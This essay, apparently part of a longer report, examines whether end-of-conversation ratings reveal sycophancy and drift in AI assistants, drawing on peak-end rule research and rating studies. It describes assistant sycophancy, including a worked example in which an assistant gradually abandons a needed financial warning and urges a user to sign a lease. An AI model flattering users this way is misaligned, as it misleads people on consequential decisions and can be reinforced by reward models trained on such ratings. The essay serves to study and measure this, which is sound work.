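# Do end-of-conversation ratings reveal sycophancy and drift in AI assistants?

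## What an end-of-conversation rating is, and the argument against trusting it

An end-of-conversation rating is a single judgment that someone gives of a whole conversation with an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, after it ends. It may be a thumbs up or down, a number of stars, or a response to a short survey. Developers use these ratings to check whether a new version of an assistant suits people better than the old one, and some also use them to train the next version. Both uses assume that the rating fairly summarizes the conversation.

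One reason to distrust an end-of-conversation rating is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, then began to withdraw it within days. A user who has spent half an hour hearing that a bad plan is a good one may well leave five stars. The problem is harder when an assistant starts out frank and gradually gives way, because one number then has to cover both the good half of the conversation and the bad half.

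### What people rate, when, and who does the rating

A conversation consists of turns, each made up of a user's message and the assistant's reply. A turn-level rating judges one reply, and a whole-conversation rating covers all of them. Microsoft's *Collecting feedback from users*, a lesson on building assistants with its Copilot Studio software, describes both. Users can give any reply a thumbs up or down, and an optional survey at the end asks for a rating of one to five stars. The two sets of results appear in separate charts.

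Ratings of single replies aren't always clearly separate from ratings of whole conversations. When a ChatGPT user rates one reply with a thumbs up or down, the company may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a Claude user does the same, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a large set of Claude thumbs ratings to study how the assistant affects its users' judgment. They treated each one as a rating of the entire conversation, which they list among the limitations of their analysis. A thumbs up on the fourth of twelve replies may mean that the answer helped or that the conversation is going well, and the click alone doesn't show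 which.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has the clearest whole-session rating of these, a survey that asks, "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that the answer is recorded as a satisfaction metric, without a transcript unless the user separately agrees to share one. The company says it does not train on the responses, though it may train on the more ambiguous thumb ratings.

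The timing of a rating matters as much as its scope. A user can rate a reply during the conversation. A retrospective rating comes after the conversation, from memory or with the transcript in view, but before the user knows how the advice turned out. A hindsight rating comes once the user knows. Someone who asks an assistant about a lease may sincerely give it five stars that evening and, just as sincerely, one star a year later. A survey that appears when the chat closes can collect only the five-star rating.

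*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to rate a conversation. In the standard arrangement, a person chats with a system and rates that same chat. In the alternative, someone else rates the transcript. Outside readers let researchers reuse old conversations, though Smith and colleagues warn that people may find it harder to judge a conversation they took no part in. The outside reader can also be an AI. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 4 read each full transcript and scored it from 1 to 9 for agreement and for flattery. Such a reader has not been flattered in the conversation, and it answers a question about flattery, while the user usually answers one about satisfaction. If its ratings disagree with the user's, either difference could be the cause.

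Whole-conversation ratings can still catch faults that ratings of single replies miss. Smith and colleagues point out that the quality of a conversation depends on more than the quality of each reply, and that faults such as repetition and self-contradiction only emerge over many turns. Drift is a fault of this kind. A rater who looks at one reply at a time could pass every reply in a conversation that reaches an absurd conclusion, since each is only slightly less critical than the one before. But Smith and colleagues also warn that a single evaluation at the end may not account for changes during the conversation. In one of their designs, the rater marks each of six replies during the chat and then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5, so the marks can be compared with the final score.

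### Sycophancy and sycophantic drift

Researchers roughly agree on what sycophancy is but measure it in quite different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some of the measures in use: agreement with false claims, endorsement of a user's actions in a personal quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question the user's framing of a problem. An assistant may score high on one measure and low on another, so whether it counts as sycophantic depends a good deal on the test used.

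*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where the assistant validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In its grading procedure, a language model first classifies the user's claim as, for instance, valid, refuted, unsupported or genuinely disputed. The model then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The procedure flags the reply only if the assistant failed to challenge something that warranted a challenge. Attacking a valid claim is also a mistake, but it is not sycophancy.

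*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives a related definition with three conditions, all of which must hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the reply shifts toward that cue; and the shift compromises accuracy, independence or warranted correction. Warmth alone does not meet this definition, and neither does a change of mind in response to new evidence. Here, sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user where evidence or good judgment does not support it, which is close to both definitions.

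Sycophantic drift is an increase in sycophancy over the course of a conversation. Suppose a man asks an assistant about his plan to put his savings into a shop that rents out cargo bikes. In turns 1 and 2 the assistant tells him bluntly that the shop needs about forty rentals a week to cover its rent, that his trial month brought in fifteen a week, and that he shouldn't sign a lease until he knows why. He answers that everyone he has told loves the idea. In turns 3 and 4 the assistant calls that encouraging but still asks for a second trial. He says he has wanted this since he was twenty. By turn 5 the assistant is calling the gap between fifteen and forty "a challenge", and by turns 6 and 7 "something to keep an eye on". In turn 8 it gives the gap half a sentence, after two paragraphs about names for the shop. In turn 9 it praises how carefully he has thought everything through. In turn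 10 he asks whether to sign, and the assistant replies, "You've done the work. Trust yourself and sign."

He has offered no new figure since the first turn. The exchange meets all three conditions set by Li and colleagues: he signalled what he hoped for, the assistant moved that way, and it dropped a warning he needed. If he had come back in turn 5 with a signed contract from a delivery firm for twenty-five bikes a week, the assistant could rightly have changed its verdict just as far.

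*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) counts drift more strictly. A judge records the assistant's verdict at each of five turns, and a conversation counts as drift if the first verdict does not match the simulated user's side and the last one does. By that measure, an assistant that gives in to the user in its first reply shows no drift, so the level of sycophancy and its growth are separate quantities. A count of verdicts also misses most of what happens in the bike-shop conversation, where a finer scale is needed to track how the assistant drops its caveats well before it recommends the lease.

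### Three conversations in numbers

Suppose that each turn of three ten-turn conversations has two scores, both from 0 to 10. The pleasure score measures how pleased the user was on reading the reply, with 5 as neutral. The candour score measures how far the reply says what the evidence supports, regardless of what the user hopes to hear. A series of turn-by-turn scores is called the conversation's moment profile. The numbers are invented, and later sections use the same ones.

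| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (steady), pleasure | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| A (steady), candour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| B (drifting), pleasure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6.4 |
| B (drifting), candour | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 |
| C (late correction), pleasure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5.3 |
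| C (late correction), candour | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.6 |

Conversation B is the one about the bike shop. Conversation C is identical for the first eight turns. In turn 9, the assistant tells the man that it has been too encouraging and that the gap in rentals is as wide as ever. He dislikes hearing this and is only a little happier by turn 10, but he leaves with the right advice about the lease.

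Ranked by mean candour, A comes first, C second and B last. C arguably ties with A, since the decision came at the end and the assistant had got it right by then, but any sensible ranking puts B last. Ranked by mean pleasure, B comes first and C last, so a user who rates by pleasure would give the highest rating to the worst conversation and the lowest to the one in which the assistant admitted its mistake. This result follows from how the numbers were chosen, and whether real users take such pleasure in growing agreement is an empirical question.

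### What a reward model does with a rating

A reward model is a model fitted to human judgments, whose scores developers then use to train an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the most common kind. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each reply a score, r₁ and r₂, and the difference between the scores sets the predicted probability that people prefer the first:

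P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reply that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. In training, as OpenAI describes it, the assistant then writes several replies, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely.

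Thumbs and hearts need a slightly different set-up, because users react to one reply instead of comparing two. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took heart reactions from people using Meta's chatbot and labelled each reply 1 if it had drawn a heart and 0 if it had not. They trained a model to predict the probability of a heart from the reply, the user's latest message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation, then used that probability as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They present the heart as a practical proxy for satisfaction and do not claim to measure satisfaction itself. A heart applies to a particular reply, but a developer who wants to train on a whole-conversation rating has to decide how to divide it among the replies.

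### The argument in five premises

The case against trusting whole-conversation ratings runs as follows.

1. A rating given at the end mostly reflects the conversation's most intense moment, pleasant or unpleasant, and its ending, a pattern that psychologists call the peak-end rule.
2. Agreement pleases people, so their ratings do not penalise it, even when it is unwarranted.
3. Sycophancy grows as a conversation goes on.
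4. Users do not notice the growth.
5. A reward model fitted to the ratings passes these faults on to the assistants it helps to train.

The argument's conclusion is that whole-conversation ratings cannot show that an assistant has drifted into sycophancy, and that training on them makes the drift worse. The premises reinforce each other. Sycophancy grows over the conversation, so the most agreeable replies come last, and because users enjoy agreement, those replies are also the most pleasant. The rating then depends on the most intense moment and the last one, which in conversation B are the same moment.

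Only the second half of the argument depends on premise 5. Ratings may be poor evidence about the assistant even if the developer never trains on them. If the developer does train on them, other rewards may outweigh the ratings.

The argument doesn't need premise 1 either. Users who accurately averaged their pleasure over every moment would still rate B (6.4) above A (6.0) and C (5.3). The peak-end rule, which averages the last score and the score furthest from neutral, gives the same order with wider gaps. B gets 9, A gets 6, and C, whose most intense moment is the unpleasant turn 9, gets 3. Accurate averaging would make one thing worse, because it ignores the order of events. If conversation B ran backwards, from flattery to frankness, its mean pleasure would still be 6.4, so drift and its opposite would get the same rating.

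If premise 3 is false and sycophancy stays level, there is no drift to detect, but an assistant that flatters throughout could still get good ratings. The argument would then be about sycophancy in general, with no special concern about long conversations. Premise 4 matters mainly for users who would object if they noticed the sycophancy increasing. Users who notice it and enjoy it will rate the conversation well anyway. Others may rate the conversation poorly because they find each gushing reply tiresome, without noticing that the gushing has increased.

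The argument depends much more on premise 2. Suppose unwarranted praise irritates people, and the last two pleasure scores in B are 3 and 2 instead of 8 and 9. The mean falls to 5.2, below A's. A user who judged mostly by the ending would rate the conversation lower still, so premise 1 would make ratings better at catching late drift. The claim about training also needs a stronger form of premise 2 than the claim about ratings. Ratings will miss sycophancy if users merely don't mark it down, but training on those ratings will encourage it only if users mark it up at least some of the time.

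## The peak-end rule and duration neglect

Premise 1, the peak-end rule, comes from psychological research since the early 1990s on how people judge an episode that has just ended. It is usually paired with duration neglect, the finding that the length of the episode hardly affects that judgment. The best-known experiments used film clips, cold water and colonoscopies, and later evidence has supported duration neglect more strongly than the peak-end rule.

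### The original experiments

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short clips with no plot, such as a puppy playing with a flower or a medical film of an amputation. Each of the twelve test clips had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times that length, and each student saw only one of the two. While watching, the students moved a knob to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort it had given them overall.

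The researchers took two numbers from each recording: the most extreme reading and the mean of the last ten seconds. The sum of the two had an average correlation with students' overall marks of .78 for the pleasant clips and .69 for the unpleasant ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. After allowing for peak and end, the researchers found almost no relation between the marks and the length of the clip (.06 and −.02). The students gave length little weight even though they had noticed it, guessing on average that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones. Longer versions of the unpleasant clips did get worse marks, but the students' discomfort had also risen as they watched. Two of the pleasant clips, the puppy and some waves on a beach, got lower marks for pleasure in the long version, although nearly all of the extra footage was still pleasant.

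This is better evidence that people don't add up moments than that they rely on peaks and ends in particular. In the unpleasant clips, peak and end correlated at .91, because a clip that slowly gets harder to bear is at its worst when it stops. The end therefore added little information to the peak for those clips. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average feeling over each clip, but dropped it because it "offered no new information", which suggests that the average carried much the same information as the peak and end.

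*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which 32 men each went through two painful trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C, which still hurts, but less. About half did the long trial first. On a scale from 0 to 14, discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by an average of 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 men chose the long one. So did 24 of 37 people in a second run without the discomfort scale.

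Someone trying to minimize pain would never choose the long trial, since it repeats the short one and then adds half a minute of discomfort. About half of the men correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer. The choices also varied as the peak-end rule predicts. Of the 21 men whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, so the two trials had about the same peak and end for them, and their choices split almost evenly.

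Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied patients at a Toronto hospital during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera that was often painful at the time. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives the main results. Patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. That rating had a correlation of .67 with the average of peak and end discomfort, but only .03 with duration, although the examinations varied a great deal around their mean of 23 minutes. The physicians who performed the examinations judged their patients' discomfort in much the same way, also disregarding duration. They showed this effect without having felt the pain, so asking an outside reader to rate a conversation from its transcript may not remove it.

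Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested whether a better ending causes a better memory, which correlations can't show. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, they randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or an extended one, in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest for up to three minutes before taking it out. The last few minutes hurt less in the extended version (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10), and patients who had it rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

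Peak pain was about 8 in both groups, so weighting the peak and end equally predicts a gap of 0.45 between the groups. Average pain differed by only 0.2. The actual improvement of 0.5 is much closer to the peak-end prediction, but with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way, it doesn't rule out a prediction based on average pain.

Comparisons between individual patients within the trial point in the other direction. Average pain predicted their ratings best, with a correlation of .56, against .44 for peak pain and .33 for final pain. Given those last two figures, the sum of peak and final pain could have reached a correlation of about .54 at most, still below the average's, unless patients with worse peaks tended to have milder endings.

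The effect on behaviour was weaker still. Over about the next five years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the ordinary group returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) reports only that return rates were significantly higher, which makes the result sound firmer than it was.

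### The formula, the average and the sum

In its usual form, the rule is a weighted average of two scores:

rating = w × peak + (1 − w) × end

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and at 0.5 the two moments count equally. The obvious alternatives use every turn. For a conversation of n turns with pleasure scores s₁ to sₙ, where 5 is neutral, they are:

average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

sum = (s₁ − 5) + (s₂ − 5) + … + (sₙ − 5)

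The sum has to count from neutral. Otherwise every dull turn would add five points of pleasure.

The table applies all three to the conversations from the previous section and to two new ones. In D and E, two people try to get an assistant to repair a spreadsheet formula, which takes one of them ten turns and the other forty. In each conversation, one reply is infuriating and scores 2, while every other reply, including the last, is mildly annoying and scores 4. The peak is again the score furthest from neutral, and w is 0.5.

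| Conversation | Peak | End | Peak-end | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (steady) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | +10 |
| B (drifting) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6.4 | +14 |
| C (late correction) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5.3 | +3 |
| D (10 annoying turns) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | −12 |
| E (40 annoying turns) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.95 | −42 |

The sum ranks A, B and C in the same order as the other two measures. The peak-end rule gives C, which the user mostly enjoyed, the same score as the two miserable sessions with the spreadsheet. The choice of the weight w doesn't affect the order of A, B and C, because w drops out in A and B, where the peak equals the end, and C's score always falls between 2 and 4.

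The definition of the peak matters more. C has both warm moments and a cold one, and someone who remembers the best moment instead of the most extreme one would use a peak of 7. C would then score 5.5, and it would overtake A if the peak had more than two-thirds of the weight. This problem didn't arise with the colonoscopy patients, because their experience varied only in how painful it was.

Unlike the average, the peak-end score also depends on the order of events. If B ran backwards, its score would drop from 9 to 7, so a user who followed the rule would prefer the original, in which the assistant became more sycophantic.

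D and E show duration neglect. E, the longer session, is three and a half times as bad as D by the sum and equally bad by the peak-end rule. It is very slightly better by the average, because the one infuriating reply is a smaller share of it. Duration neglect therefore counts against the sum, but it doesn't help in choosing between the peak-end rule and the average, since neither gives weight to length itself.

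An older experiment by Varey and Kahneman, described by Kahneman and colleagues, separates the measures a little better. People read a series of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given at five-minute intervals, and judged how bad the episode was. They thought 2-5-8-4 was much less bad than 2-5-8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The sum rises from 15 to 19, the opposite of what people judged. The average falls from 5 to 4.75 and the peak-end score falls from 8 to 6. Both changes match the direction of people's judgments, but only the peak-end score falls by enough to explain a large difference.

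Whether the peak-end rule and duration neglect are mistakes depends on whether an episode should be judged by the sum of its moments. Fredrickson and Kahneman argue that it should, because anyone who agrees that nine painful injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth is already summing the pain. The same reasoning implies temporal monotonicity, the rule that extra pain at the end must make an episode worse and extra pleasure must make it better. The men who chose the longer cold-water trial broke this rule.

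Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin set out the conditions more formally. The score for each moment must measure how good or bad that moment is, on a scale with a real neutral point. Every moment must count equally, whenever it occurs. Someone must also make what they call a "separate value judgment" that pleasure and pain are a relevant way to evaluate the episode, and they say this is not true of every outcome.

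It is much easier to accept that ignoring duration is a mistake when people rate the pain of holding a hand in cold water, where nothing else is at stake, than when they rate advice about a lease. Forty pleasant turns aren't four times as good as ten that lead to the same decision, and many users would rather skip the extra thirty. A user who ignores length when rating advice may therefore be sensible. But a developer who wants to know how much of a conversation was sycophantic needs ratings that reflect length. If users neglect it, three flattering turns can get the same rating as thirty.

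### How the rule has held up

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), the largest review of the evidence, combined 174 effect sizes. The correlation between peak-end scores and later evaluations was .58 (95% confidence interval .49 to .66). That is large by the standards of psychology, though it leaves about two-thirds of the variation in evaluations unexplained. Peak and end together predicted evaluations better than an episode's beginning, least intense moment or trend. The effect of duration was close to zero.

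The same review found that the overall average predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end score. This is a serious problem for premise 1, that the rating *mostly* reflects two moments. Armitage adds that the review suggests a larger effect for the peak than for the end, and the argument about drift relies heavily on the end.

One reason for the near tie is that the two predictors usually move together. If one person enjoys nearly all of a film and another dislikes nearly all of it, the first will probably have the higher peak, the higher ending and the higher average. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin showed in 2008 that these measures are often highly correlated. According to *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019), that work showed that the correlations get stronger as experiences vary more, both between people and over time. Across the invented conversations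 A, B and C, the peak-end score and the average have a correlation of .99, even though they differ by more than two points for both B and C. A researcher who had only the correlation between ratings and each predictor could hardly tell which one the users were following.

In data from real people, the effects of peak and end can be hard to separate from that of the average. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, gave 401 people a tiring mental arithmetic task and asked about their discomfort once a minute. The discomfort people later remembered correlated .84 with the peak, .76 with the end and .86 with the average, but −.03 with the length of the task. Peak and end together explained 73% of the variation in remembered discomfort, and adding the average explained another 3.8 percentage points. Adding peak and end to the average explained another 2.4 points. Experiments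 that change only the ending, like the colonoscopy trial, are therefore more useful here than more correlations.

When an experience is long or mixed, its average tends to predict how people judge it better than its peak and end do. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such cases. When people in three national samples reconstructed a whole day piece by piece, their average feeling weighted by time was the best predictor of how they judged the day, and they largely ignored how it ended. The average was also the best predictor for holidays of 2 to 16 days. The length of a meal had little influence on how people remembered it, but neither did its peak or its end, so duration neglect can evidently hold where the peak-end rule fails.

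Strijbosch and colleagues deliberately tested a mixed experience. They had 40 students watch a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes in which two scientists joyfully wake an android, played by the viewer, before one of them kills the other and unplugs the android. The students then retold the story and rated how they had felt in each part. The most positive moment explained 42% of the variation in their overall ratings straight afterwards, and the average explained 29%. Neither ratings of the ending nor the peak-end score significantly predicted the overall ratings. On a nine-point scale, the students' mean rating was 3.8 for the final part but 5.9 for the whole film. The study isn't enough to dismiss the peak-end rule for all varied experiences, as the researchers come close to doing, because it had only 40 students and they had to reconstruct their momentary feelings from memory. Its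 results do fit with those for days and holidays.

Tully and Meyvis also challenged the end effect directly in *Questioning the End Effect* (2016), arguing that people do not inherently give endings extra weight when they look back on an experience. Hsu and colleagues, who did find a separate effect of the end, suggest that differences in design may explain such disagreements. In their task, the hardest stretch always came somewhere in the middle, so they could separate the effect of a hard moment from the effect of its position.

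An ending may matter when it changes what the episode meant, which would reconcile some of these results. Fredrickson and Kahneman mention an experiment on queues in which people who joined an unusually short line stayed happy for quite a while even when it moved slowly. Eventually they gave up hope of a quick finish, and their overall evaluations reflected only that disappointment. The end of a queue settles whether the wait was worth it, but an ordinary day usually has no such ending.

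Delay can also weaken the peak-end rule, though studies disagree about how soon. In research on holidays, peaks and ends predicted people's evaluations the next day and three weeks later, but not after seven weeks. In the virtual-reality study, the average explained more of the variation than the peak-end score after only about a week (46% versus 29%). Colonoscopy patients still followed the peak-end pattern a month later. A survey that appears as soon as a chat closes falls well within the period when the rule has predicted evaluations best.

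### What kind of conversation would fit

Some recent evidence from software supports the peak-end rule. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, had 32 students learn four or eight words in a phone app, then watch a replay and rate how they had felt on each page. Their overall ratings correlated at .76 with the mean of the peak and end ratings, and at .31 with the average across all pages. Doubling the number of words made no significant difference, although with 16 students in each group only a large effect would have shown up.

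In a second experiment with 56 students, Xie and Li used brighter colours and cartoon-like graphics on the page that announced the task was complete, on the final check-in page, or on both. Either change raised the overall rating of the session, but the two together raised it by less than the sum of their separate gains. A warm sign-off from an assistant might well raise ratings too. But these sessions lasted only a few minutes and ended on a page designed to feel like an ending. Many conversations with an assistant just stop when the user has the answer, and the user may return to the same thread the next day.

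That probably matters, because an ending seems to need to be recognized as one. In an earlier experiment by Fredrickson, people spent several hours talking with someone they had just met. Among those who believed the acquaintance was ending that day, feelings during the final session closely matched judgments of the whole relationship. Among those who expected to continue another day, the two did not match at all. The man with the bike shop, who asks whether to sign and gets an answer, is closer to the people who expected an ending, while a programmer who keeps one session open all week is closer to those who expected to continue.

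The wording of the survey question may also matter. Hsu and colleagues cite a proposal by Zauberman, Diehl and Ariely that people lean more on how an experience began when they judge it as information, and more on how it ended when they judge it as a pleasure. Users might therefore rely more on early turns to answer "Was this advice useful?" and more on late turns to answer "Did you enjoy this conversation?" A row of unlabelled stars lets users decide which of these to rate. Mentioning the conversation's length would also affect ratings, since people give weight to duration when something draws their attention to it, as a visible message counter probably would.

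So the rule should work best when a conversation is short, has one moment that stands out and a clear ending, and evokes mostly good or mostly bad feelings, and when the user rates how it felt within minutes. A request for a recipe hardly has a peak. Conversation B fits quite well, because its most intense moment is the last one, when the man gets the blessing he was hoping for. Conversation C is harder to judge because it mixes several warm turns with a cold one, and the average has tended to predict ratings of mixed experiences better. If the man judged both conversations by their averages, the gap between B and C would shrink from six points to about one, or roughly half a star out of five.

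## Whether conversations are judged by their peaks and endings

If premise 1 holds for AI assistants, a user's rating of a conversation should depend heavily on the best or worst reply and on the last one, and only slightly on the others. Testing this requires conversations in which the same person scored every reply and then the whole conversation, and such data are scarce. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) checked several popular conversation datasets for *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* and found only one in which the users themselves had given both kinds of satisfaction score. That dataset consisted of chit-chat, so they collected their own.

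### What users know that outside raters miss

A final rating that differs from the average rating of the replies isn't necessarily wrong. A clarifying question may seem like a delay when the assistant asks it, but later turn out to be why the answer was good. Smith and colleagues argue that a conversation is more than the sum of its parts, and they have some evidence. They compared a chatbot called BlenderBot with three variants that they expected to do worse, asking people which they preferred, which seemed more human and which was more interesting. When people rated one chatbot at a time, BlenderBot won more often on final scores than on scores for single replies in all nine comparisons. Against a variant with no training on dialogue, for example, it won 71% of the time on final preference scores and 64% on scores for single replies. The final scores were therefore more sensitive to the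 expected differences, but they also varied more when the researchers repeated the comparisons.

Users also know what they want from a conversation, and they don't always tell the assistant. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), a study of perceived empathy in conversations with AI, describes a participant who marked the assistant down for not offering videos of inspiring leadership talks. The participant had never asked for any, so someone reading the transcript could not have predicted that score.

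Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, compared outside readers' ratings of chatbot conversations with the users' own. They took 1,920 conversations with four chatbots, which the users had already rated, and had three outsiders read and rate each one. The outsiders' ratings had a correlation of only .32 with the users'. When GPT-4 rated the conversations using detailed instructions, the correlation was .59.

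Some of that gap comes from the outsiders, who barely agreed with each other about overall quality (0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4's better result also suggests that the transcripts held more information about the users' opinions than the human readers picked up. And the users were acting out an emotional situation that the researchers had assigned, so they had no real goal of their own. When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the ratings for each chatbot, users' and outsiders' ratings correlated at .97, although their rankings matched less well (.61). Outside readers may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two versions people like better, but probably not for judging how a particular conversation went.

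In a 45-day study by Chu and colleagues, 51 people at a university brought their own questions to a chat service in which other people, using search engines, played the assistant. Outsiders who later read the conversations gave the same score as the user, on a five-grade scale, for 39% of turns but only 33% of whole conversations. Merging the top two grades, "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", raised agreement to 68% and 62%. Users' overall scores seem to include something that is harder for outsiders to see than the quality of a single reply. In the worst disagreements, users' most common complaint was that a reply had been too short to be useful.

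Part of what users know may just be their own taste. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) presents an AI judge that reads a user's past ratings and conversations before scoring a new reply, then adjusts for how that person uses the scale. It predicted people's own scores better than a general-purpose AI judge did. Predicting users' ratings without that kind of history is hard even for a capable model. Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o read each conversation and predict how empathetic the user had found it. GPT-4o chose the correct level out of five 49% of the time, while always choosing the most common level would have been correct 47% of the time.

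These results are a good reason to ask the user, as long as the question is about the user's experience. The man with the bike shop knows better than any reader how pleased he was with the conversation, but not whether fifteen rentals a week will cover the rent.

### What one poor reply does to a rating

Suh and colleagues also provide the most direct recent evidence on bad moments. They asked employees of a large technology company to take everyday problems to an assistant at least five times over about four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of four assistants: GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to be more empathetic, Llama 2, or GPT-3.5 with an extra step that kept track of what the user wanted. The 109 people who finished the study had 695 conversations, averaging ten turns each. About 44% were requests for information or help with a task, and the rest concerned personal problems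 or difficulties at work.

After each conversation, the user scored every reply for empathy from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), or marked it as not applicable. They gave each reply one overall score and seven more for particular aspects. Some of these aspects were broad, such as whether the assistant understood the user's goals and whether it responded appropriately, so the scores cover much of what people would usually call a helpful answer. The user then answered questions about their mood and how the conversation had gone, and then rated the whole conversation on the same seven aspects. Suh and colleagues averaged those seven ratings into one overall rating.

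Conversations with at least one poor reply were rated 0.66 points lower overall on the five-point scale, after allowing for the assistant, the topic and the user's characteristics. The effect size was large, at 1.14 standard deviations, and the difference was greater than the 0.47-point gap between the best-rated and worst-rated assistants. A poor reply also predicted lower scores for task success, engagement and how positive the interaction had been. Among users aged 26 to 55, willingness to use the assistant again was nearly a point lower when the conversation included a poor reply.

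Simple averaging could produce much of the observed difference, even if one bad moment doesn't spoil a conversation. Users marked more than half of all replies as not applicable, so a typical conversation had only four or five scored replies. If one of those drops from 4 to 2, the average falls by more than 0.4. With ten scored replies, the same drop would lower the average by only 0.2, less than a third of the observed difference. The group with "at least one" poor reply also includes conversations with several, and two such drops in a typical conversation lower the average by almost 0.9.

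A stricter test would compare conversations that have the same average reply score, with and without a very bad reply. Suh and colleagues report a statistical model that includes whether a conversation contains a poor reply but not the scores of the other replies, so a poor reply may partly be a sign that the whole conversation went badly.

The order of the questions creates another problem. Users scored the replies after the conversation had ended, so a disappointing finish may have affected their scores for the middle. They then gave the overall rating within minutes of reviewing every reply, which could have made a poor reply unusually easy to remember or pushed them towards averaging the scores they had just given. Someone asked for a star rating when a chat closes has not done this review.

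Conversations with a poor reply were also longer, at 11.7 turns compared with 9.5. A longer conversation has more chances to include a poor reply, but a poor reply can also make the conversation longer. One participant wanted detailed guidance on losing weight and preparing for a week of backpacking, got general tips, and needed four rounds of feedback to get a usable plan. Chu and colleagues found the opposite in conversational search, where satisfying conversations had slightly more replies than unsatisfying ones (3.15 compared with 2.62), probably because good answers encouraged people to keep asking. In both cases, quality partly determines length, so a correlation between length and ratings can't show whether users neglect duration.

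The results also can't separate bad moments from bad endings, because Suh and colleagues checked whether a conversation had a poor reply anywhere but didn't report a separate effect for the last reply. A conversation can easily end on one of its worst moments, as when one user asked for a short introduction to put in an email, got five paragraphs, complained, got five more, and gave up. Another user singled out some closing encouragement for "leaving the conversation in a positive way", which suggests that some people notice endings.

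Finally, the assistants in the study are old, so some of the complaints, about generic lists of advice or forgotten details, probably apply less to the assistants of late 2026. If poor replies have become rarer, each one may stand out more, or users may forgive it more easily, but the 2025 data can't show which.

### Whether the last reply counts for more

The evidence on endings is older and comes from simpler chatbots or from people playing the assistant. Smith and colleagues predicted the final score people gave a chat from the marks they gave each of six replies during it. Marks for later replies generally predicted the final score better, which the researchers interpret as a possible recency bias, a tendency to give extra weight to the latest information.

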